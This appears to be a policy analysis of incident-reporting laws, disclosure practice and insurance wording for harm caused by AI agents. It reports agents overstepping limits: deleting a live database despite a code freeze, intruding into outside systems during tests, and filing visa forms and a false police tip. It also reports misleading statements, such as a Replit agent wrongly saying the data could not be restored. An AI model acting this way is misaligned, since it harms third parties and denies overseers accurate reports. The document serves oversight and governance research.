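California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers. In California, that means a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's figure. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, all three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The definition has four categories:

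- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), or their alteration or theft, with death or bodily injury as a result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

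A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under California's law, the incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. An agent that ignored a code freeze might count as having escaped its user's control. Because the law counts intangible property, a deletion that cost more than $1 billion could then qualify, but the loss in the example is several thousand times smaller.

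The deception category does not cover the Replit incident either. The laws count only deception of the frontier developer, and only if it indicates a catastrophic risk. Replit's agent wrongly told a user, Jason Lemkin, that nobody could restore the database.

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Illinois uses the same definition, so the example doesn't meet it there either, whatever the deadline.

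US federal law has no equivalent. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to the example more directly than any of the AI laws. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" or exposure of personal data, whether or not there was an attacker. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also treats a temporary loss of access as a breach, so the incident still counts as one even if the data is restored.

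The travel company is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. It must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Some customers may arrive at a hotel that has no booking for them, so the company should probably report the breach. It must also tell the customers if the risk is high. If the company had restored everything within an hour, it would probably only have needed to record the breach internally. In November 2025, the Commission proposed requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

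A company that handles data on the controller's behalf is a processor, and must notify the controller of a breach without undue delay. In the example, the host is a processor, and the agent's vendor may be one too if customer records pass through its servers. If the PocketOS accident had happened in Europe, PocketOS would have had to alert the car rental firms, and each firm would have had to decide whether to notify its data protection authority.

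Under the GDPR, the company's report to the authority must include the kind of data lost, roughly how many people were affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. It does not have to include the agent's name, the model's version or the permissions the agent held. Ten companies could therefore report deletions by the same product to ten authorities without anyone noticing the connection.

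US breach laws are narrower. All 50 states have one, but Merken and Scarcella describe them as dealing with breaches that expose certain personal information. They would not normally cover a deletion that exposes nothing.

### Security rules for products and essential services

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, and its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect its product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and, for an incident, a final report within another month. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

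This is the one general law that could require the agent's vendor to report the incident. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the availability or integrity of "sensitive or important data or functions". An agent wiping a live database after a routine instruction arguably meets that description, and the phrase "could harm" would also cover near misses. But the Act's preamble explains severe incidents mainly through attacks on a manufacturer's own development or update process. A vendor could reply that its agent carried out a valid command with valid credentials, and that nothing had compromised the product's security. The argument for reporting is stronger if the agent bypassed a protection that the vendor had advertised, such as a read-only mode.

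A coding agent that users download is a product under the Act, but a purely web-based service generally is not, unless it provides remote functions that such a product needs.

Web services and hosts may instead fall under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential and important organisations. It requires a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later. An incident is significant if, for example, it has severely disrupted the organisation's services or could do so. Losing one customer's database would rarely disrupt a whole hosting business, so the example probably does not qualify as significant.

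### Rules for financial firms and listed companies

The answer would be different if the travel company were a bank, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to the EU's financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers unplanned events that damage the availability or integrity of data, whatever the cause. A firm must report an incident as major if it affects critical services and meets at least two further thresholds. These include a cost above €100,000 and a loss of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements. The example would meet both if the database supported a critical service.

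The bank would have to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. It would then submit an intermediate report within 72 hours and a final report, including the root cause, about a month later. DORA therefore comes closer than the GDPR to requiring the facts that explain an agent accident. But the bank would still have to get those facts from its vendor, and its supervisor does not oversee coding agents.

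In the United States, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The definition of an incident includes an "unauthorized occurrence", and when the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2023, it said that an accident could count. An agent's deletion of data could therefore count too, but most deletions would be far too small to matter to investors, and many companies that sell or use agents are not publicly traded.

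### China, Korea and Singapore

General rules on data and networks also provide the clearest reporting duties in these three countries. If the travel company were subject to China's Personal Information Protection Law, it would have to notify the authorities immediately, because the law covers the loss of personal data as well as leaks. It would not have to tell its customers if its response effectively prevented harm to them. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover incidents caused by software defects or human error. They set deadlines as short as one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most other operators. Their lowest reporting level includes direct losses above 5 million yuan, about three times the loss in the example.

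Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. These duties cover general preparations and would not require the agent's vendor to report a particular deletion. Korea's data protection law is more relevant because it requires a report within 72 hours of the loss, theft or leak of personal data on 1,000 or more people. It is unclear whether "loss" includes an internal deletion with no outsider involved.

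Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary, but the country's Personal Data Protection Act treats the unauthorised "disposal" of personal data as a breach. A company must report a breach affecting 500 or more people within three days of determining that it is notifiable. An agent that deletes customer records against instructions has probably disposed of them without authority.

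### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets a person who suffers damage from a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. It does not require anyone to report an accident. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and a model inside an agent could plausibly count as a component.

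For the first time, EU product liability law names the "destruction or corruption of data" as damage. The cost of restoring data also counts, but someone who can recover everything from a backup for free has not necessarily suffered a loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for data that they do not use for professional purposes. The limit on professional use is stricter for data than for physical property. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and private life can claim for the laptop, but not for files used for both. According to the directive's preamble, the stricter rule is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

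The travel company therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither would PocketOS or SaaStr. A private user might have a claim if a coding agent erased a drive of family photographs, as long as the agent was defective and entered the market after the starting date. Vendors update agents often, so courts may have to decide which updates create a new product.

The directive could still improve the evidence available after an accident. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A vendor that sells to consumers therefore has a financial reason to keep an agent's logs, at least where they would help its defence. The vendor cannot exclude this liability through its terms of service.

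### How serious an accident should be before a report is due

The example falls outside most AI laws because legislators set high thresholds. The European Commission says the focus on serious incidents filters out reports that would require no action from authorities. If nearly half of organisations experience an agent incident in a year, as the Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggested, a duty to report every incident could produce thousands of reports. Under Article 73, the national authority has only seven days after each notice to take appropriate measures. In 2025, the chairs of the EU's code of practice were already calling for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

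Reports also take time, often while engineers are still trying to recover the data. They can reveal trade secrets, customers' information or a weakness that other vendors have not yet fixed. The code allows companies to redact some information and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice. A badly designed reporting duty could even discourage safety work. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the company gains by looking less carefully.

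They still consider the existing thresholds much too high. An accident that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion will be public knowledge anyway, so a compulsory report adds little. They also consider the deception category circular. Before reporting, a developer must know whether its model practised deception and whether catastrophic risk has increased, but an investigation prompted by the report might be the only way to find out.

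*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm. This is clearly better for data loss, because whether a deletion becomes a serious incident often depends on a backup that has nothing to do with the agent. Railway's disaster copies greatly reduced the harm from the PocketOS accident, but without them the agent's behaviour and the token's excessive power would have been the same. A threshold based only on the final harm excludes the accidents that let vendors learn with the least harm.

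Wei and Heim also list the policy goal among the seven dimensions of a reporting system, and that goal largely determines which side has the better argument. If an authority intends to investigate and punish, a high threshold makes sense, because each case takes staff time and exposes a company to penalties. If it mainly wants to warn other vendors, the objections about burden and noise are weaker, because a report could give the product and version, the command, the permissions and the outcome of the recovery in a few lines. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, which makes their very high thresholds hard to justify by the burden of reporting. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because even a short report can reveal an open weakness to attackers.

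### The results for the example

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Does the example qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73; little practical effect before December 2027 | Provider of a high-risk system to the market surveillance authority | One of four serious harms | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No, a general coding agent is not high-risk |
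| AI Act, Article 55; applies | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Serious incident involving the model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Probably not; the meaning of "property" is open |
| SB 53, applies; RAISE Act, from January 2027; SB 315, adopted | Frontier developer to a state authority | Critical safety incident | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. New York: 72 hours | No |
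| GDPR; applies | Travel company to the data protection authority | Loss of personal data, unless risk is unlikely | 72 hours | Probably yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act; reporting duty applies | Software manufacturer to a national response team and ENISA | Severe incident affecting product security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Arguable for a downloaded agent |
| NIS2; applies through national laws | Essential or important organisation to a national authority or response team | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Probably not |
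| DORA; applies | Financial firm to its supervisor | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after discovery | No, but yes for a bank if a critical service was affected |
| US securities rules; apply | Listed company to investors | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after finding it material | No; too small for most listed companies |
| US state breach laws; apply | Company to individuals and some regulators | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies | No |
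| China's data protection law; applies | Company to the authorities | Leak, alteration or loss of personal data | Immediately | Yes, if the company is subject to it |
| Korea's data protection law; applies | Company to the data protection authority | Loss, theft or leak affecting 1,000 people | 72 hours | Unclear |
| Singapore's data protection law; applies | Company to the data protection authority | Breach affecting 500 people or likely to cause significant harm | Three days after assessment | Probably yes, if the company is subject to it |
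| Product Liability Directive; from 9 December 2026 | No report; individuals can claim compensation | Defective product that destroys private data | None for reporting | No, the data are professional |

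## How AI developers reported their agents' intrusions in 2026

The summer of 2026 was the first real test of reporting rules for AI. Agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were testing or using internally left their test environments and acted on the systems of outside companies and governments. The agents were not for sale, and the harm was usually intrusion rather than deletion. The cases still matter for agent products because some of these companies supply the models in products such as Cursor. They also show what developers disclose when the law leaves most of the decision to them.

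### Who told whom, and when

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an agent had broken into some of its systems. The company did not know which model the agent ran on. Five days later, OpenAI came forward and said the agent was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations and encouraged other labs to run similar reviews. The search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, dating from January. It then searched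 roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The best-documented case is from Australia, where the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence but described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36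 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI apologised. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company conceded it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

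Google disclosed its case only after The Wall Street Journal approached it. In May, Gemini had guessed credentials and entered three companies' websites during a test conducted by the security firm Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google had been one of the few labs yet to disclose a lapse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google said the episode did not show "misalignment" because the model thought the sites were part of the exercise and stopped when it realised its mistake. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) attributes the episode to human error.

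That is a poor reason for saying nothing, even if it is a fair account of the model's behaviour. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents at Meta and OpenAI, so an early warning about the test could have helped other labs whatever the reason for Gemini's behaviour.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. In another case, a model sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia's police in July. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates this group of behaviours as significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

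| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party or government told | Made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | By mid-July | By 21 July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI notified the EU | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| First three Claude intrusions | Before 30 July | Late July | By 9 September | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | Anthropic, 9 September |
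| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Probably by late July | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal, mid-September |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October | Press and Anthropic, 9 October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Police and Anthropic, by 9 October |

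The date Google learned of the intrusions is an inference. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public. That period cannot have started with the intrusions in May, so it presumably started when Google learned of them.

Some cases have less detailed public timelines. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. TNW reported that OpenAI filed an EU incident report about a hijacked German wiki. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

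### Where the time went

In several cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the intrusion. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the one in Australia. A reporting deadline does not shorten this part of the delay, because it normally starts when a company learns of an incident. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report by about 15 August instead of 10 September, but the agent would still have gone unnoticed for most of the summer. Finding intrusions sooner requires monitoring, or at least regular searches of old logs.

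The cases also show that disclosure can warn other developers. Hugging Face's announcement preceded OpenAI's, and OpenAI's prompted the review in which Anthropic found its first three intrusions. Nothing similar happened after PocketOS lost its database. One likely reason is that the developers had stored transcripts of their own tests and could search them for the same failure, whereas a vendor whose agent runs on customers' systems may have no such archive.

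In November two small organisations disclosed more than the law required. In October, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs had given an impossible task probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how both organisations published accounts on the same day. Trajectory disclosed a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers obtain informed consent beforehand, actively monitor tests and report fully afterwards. Neely argues that each side was candid because it knew the other would publish. That pressure is weaker when the affected party doesn't know that an agent was involved, as in the Medicare case before OpenAI's email.

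### What the authorities did

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI. This is a plausible reading of a threshold based on deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it. But it fits badly with the purpose of the law, SB 53, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while developers design their own safety practices. A developer's agent breaking into another company is such evidence, and the law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

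OpenAI reported the intrusion in the EU, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the intrusion may not have caused any of the AI Act's four serious harms. The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The investigation could therefore discourage companies from reporting incidents when they are unsure whether they have to. But an authority that accepted any report, however sparse, would learn little from requiring them.

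The White House made the toughest public demands. It had recently set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the task force's response to Anthropic's October disclosures. The task force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It called this process "not optional" but did not mention any penalty or means of enforcement.

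The demand has doubtful legal force because no federal reporting law backs it, and the statement itself refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord in late September that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. Political pressure can still work on companies of that size, which deal with the government constantly, but the task force may never contact a small vendor.

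At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could provide a firmer basis for reporting. It would combine incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency authority, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. It would also override state law on three functions, so its effect on the laws of California, New York and Illinois would depend on the final text.

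Australia had begun to act before the Medicare case became public. On 18 September the journalist Cam Wilson (cmwlsn) drew attention to proposed national standards that could make incident reporting compulsory, in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026). The Medicare breach then strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

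### The federal definition of a control incident

The US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on 16 October, a day after the task force met. CISA was not part of the task force when *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described it on 5 October.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. Its definitions may matter more than the practices. As Wei and Heim observed, there was no consensus on what an AI "incident" was as of July 2025. The agencies define a control incident as an event with three elements:

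- One or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator had imposed those limits to define the task or to preserve human oversight.

The event can occur in development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A control near miss is an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

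The Replit deletion would almost certainly be a control incident under the federal definition, at least if a customer such as Lemkin counts as an operator. The agent broke an explicit policy, the code freeze, and nobody had told it to delete the database. The successful rollback would make no difference, because the definition depends on whether the agent broke a limit, not on how much harm it did. This makes the definition well suited to agents that delete data.

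The definition also has gaps. It is debatable, for example, whether the agent that wiped a personal project's tables in July 2026 broke any limit, since the developer had set almost none. An unwritten expectation that a tool for comparing database structures will not erase the data might count as an implicit policy. A deletion caused by a malicious instruction hidden in a web page would fall outside the definition, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed. A customer looking at an empty database might not know for days whether the agent had followed such an instruction or acted without one. "Significant" also has no fixed meaning yet, because the agencies leave severity scores to future work.

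Several of the practices would also have helped with the earlier deletions. The agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and building mechanisms that can quickly stop it. They tell organisations to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, as happened when Cursor's agent found an over-powerful token. Hoefer adds that the guidance covers tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies. All of the guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on who adopts it.

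### Outside investigation by METR

METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and published its report on 26 August alongside OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). GovAI says that the voluntary investigations of that summer produced concrete lessons for building safer systems, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. EU rules do not require an independent investigation, so METR could examine the case only because OpenAI agreed to it.

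Outside scrutiny can help even before the investigator reads anything. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while preparing material for METR, after its own search had missed the relevant transcripts. This is only one example, but it is hard to explain as public relations because the finding was embarrassing.

CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that some critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, to investigate intrusions. These critics ask why the companies don't hire established incident response firms. Such firms know how to trace an intruder through a network but may have less experience working out why a model acted as it did, and these cases need both skills. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers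 had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. The federal agencies advise against depending on AI monitors alone.

### Proposed changes and the fear of lawsuits

GovAI's September brief makes seven recommendations for US state and EU law, most of which respond to weaknesses that the summer's cases exposed. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they had fixed them, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

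Two of the recommendations concern evidence. GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have spared Hugging Face five days of uncertainty. It also wants the law to specify what data developers must keep. Anthropic found a January intrusion in August only because it still had the transcripts. A company that deletes its customers' logs after 30 days could not search those logs for an intrusion that old.

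The remaining recommendation is to test safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report, to encourage early and candid reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. That information can prevent the next accident, but it is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company's lawyers would therefore advise it to write as little as possible and report late.

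The legal risk is probably smaller for intrusions like those of 2026 than for accidents with agent products. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself, and most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. If a vendor's agent destroys a customer's records, the customer has a definite loss and a reason to sue.

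The usual reply is that the law can protect a company's report of an accident without removing its liability for the accident itself. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests shielding companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", along with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting so that a company cannot gain protection with a misleading account. Aviation has long protected some reports in a similar way. Under a narrow version, a customer could still sue and obtain the logs, but could not use the vendor's own analysis as an admission of fault. A broader version that also covered the accident would leave customers to bear the losses from which the industry learns, and would remove one of the vendor's reasons to prevent more of them.

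A safe harbour alone would not have produced earlier reports in every case. Google kept quiet because it did not regard its case as misalignment, and OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first. A clear definition and a short deadline for a preliminary notice would address those reasons more directly.

### Vendors that build on other companies' models

Most of these measures target the companies that train models. The state laws and GovAI's recommendations on data cover frontier developers, and the signatories of the White House accord are large AI and chip companies. These measures mostly do not cover companies such as Replit or Anysphere that build products on Anthropic's models.

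Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise this approach in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's RAISE Act for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They argue that a threshold based on training compute cannot account for agents, and that an agent's autonomy, tools and setting are better measures of risk. By those criteria, a coding agent with write access to a live database would count as high-risk even if it ran on a model trained with modest computing power. Developers, vendors and the companies that use agents would all need a way to report incidents.

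Their strongest argument is that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot observe what happens on a vendor's servers and so has no incident to report. The developer of a hosted model may at least hold the prompts and outputs for a time, but it may not know that a command the model generated deleted someone's bookings.

Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reports cheaper to file. This matters particularly for small vendors, which have no staff to review millions of transcripts. Extending the reporting duty to every user of an agent would produce many trivial reports, so a sensible extension would probably start with agents that can change or delete live data.

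The federal measures could apply to vendors in two ways. The October practices "may also apply to deployers" of highly capable agents, and the definition of a control incident covers agents in ordinary use. The task force's demand could also apply to agent products indirectly, because it covers incidents involving a company's models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was running inside Cursor when PocketOS lost its database. Read literally, the demand would require Anthropic to disclose a similar deletion today, but the vendor and the hosting company would hold much of the evidence.

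NIST has started to work on this division of responsibility. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announced a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and its list of future work includes clarifying who does what among model developers, deployers and users. Anthropic has revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), but this change applies only to its own tests.

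## What insurance policies and vendor contracts say about agent losses

A business that loses data because of an agent can seek compensation from its own insurer or from the agent's vendor, which may also be insured. An insurer that expects to pay for such losses has a reason to demand safeguards, so the wording of policies affects how much insurers will try to control agent products.

Suppose that a US company takes bookings online and uses another company's coding agent. The agent deletes the live database with credentials that the booking company gave it, and the backups turn out to be useless. The company spends $150,000 on rebuilding its records and loses $350,000 in profit in the meantime, a total of $500,000. There is no attacker. Three common types of policy might respond:

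- Commercial general liability insurance pays when other people claim against a business for bodily injury, damage to their property, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.
- Cyber insurance pays a business's own costs after an incident, such as data recovery and lost income, as well as some claims by others.
- Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) pays when customers claim that a technology company's product or service failed them.

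The booking company's general liability policy doesn't cover the company's own losses, because it pays only for harm to others. The vendor's general liability policy is more relevant, because the vendor can ask its insurer to pay if the booking company sues.

### General liability and lost data

That insurer would almost certainly refuse, even without an AI exclusion. The standard US policy defines property damage as physical injury to tangible property or the loss of its use. The legal reference text *Section 10.7 Property Damage Liability* reproduces the definition, which includes the sentence "electronic data is not tangible property". The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for US insurers, added that wording in 2001.

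The position was less clear before then. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that Ingram Micro, a computer wholesaler, had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped data from its systems. That case concerned a property policy, which covers a company's own losses. Bodden (2005), in *Tangible Cash for an Intangible Loss?*, found that courts tended to deny cover for the lost data itself under older liability policies, though some businesses successfully claimed for the loss of use of hardware.

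The hardware argument would not help the booking company much, because its database ran on rented servers that still worked after the deletion. The standard form also separately excludes damages arising from the loss or corruption of electronic data, or from being unable to access it. PropertyCasualty360's *Comparison Of The 2007 ISO-CGL Forms With The 2013 ISO-CGL Forms* (2013) finds this exclusion in the 2007 form and explains that it complements the definition.

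Businesses can buy back some of the missing cover, but neither of ISO's two options fits the example. The first, described in Rough Notes' *Risk Management*, is an endorsement (an attachment that changes a policy) that covers data loss only when it follows physical damage to something tangible. The second is a separate form, CG 00 65, which covers data losses caused by an accident or a negligent mistake. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015), that form excludes mistakes in providing computer products or services, so it wouldn't cover the vendor, and it excludes the policyholder's own data, so it wouldn't cover the booking company either.

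CG 00 65 might help a business outside the computer industry, such as an accounting firm whose agent deletes a client's files. But its wording predates agents, and it excludes unauthorised deletion by the firm or its employees, temporary workers and volunteers. An agent is not an employee, temporary worker or volunteer, but an insurer could argue that the firm acted through its software.

General liability policies already provided very little cover for deleted data, so the new AI exclusions change little there. They matter more when an agent's mistake injures someone, because the standard exclusion for electronic data has made an exception for bodily injury since 2013. If an agent wiped a lift company's maintenance schedule and a neglected lift injured a passenger, the company could still be covered under the older wording, but an AI exclusion could remove that cover.

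### The wording of the new exclusions

ISO's three general liability endorsements on generative AI became available in January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints them in full. Each insurer decides whether to attach one to a policy. W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, wrote its own, much broader exclusion for other types of policy.

| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
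| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers' liability, errors and omissions, fiduciary liability | Any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |

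The definition of generative AI that PropertyCasualty360 reprints covers any system that has learned from data and can produce content or answers. Its examples include text and code, so the model inside a coding agent clearly qualifies. The words "arising out of" broaden the exclusion further. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several causes of a loss. If a builder used AI for one estimate, the exclusion could apply to a later claim about the whole project.

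PropertyCasualty360 presents the endorsements as a clarification, because general liability policies were never written with this kind of exposure in mind. It also concedes that adding one will generally reduce cover, because the policies did not previously exclude AI. The reduction matters more to a policyholder, since an insurer normally has to pay for injuries from any cause it has not excluded, even if nobody considered that cause when setting the price.

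Berkley's exclusion is broader in almost every respect. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its central phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The exclusion also applies to non-generative AI and to AI used by someone other than the policyholder. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reproduces its definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, probably including a spam filter. The definition is close to the EU AI Act's but omits the Act's references to autonomy and adaptiveness.

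The same wording appears in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a lawyer's presentation to a forum of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London. The listed examples include products that incorporate AI, promises made by a chatbot, failure to notice AI-generated content from somebody else, and inadequate policies or training on AI.

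For a company that sells a coding agent, an E&O policy with this exclusion would be nearly worthless, because every claim about its main product would involve AI. The exclusion is more dangerous for firms that use agents in ordinary professional work and do not read their renewal documents closely. It also gives firms no reason to be careful, because a firm that keeps its agent away from live data loses the same cover as one that gives its agent full access.

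### Filings and policies in force

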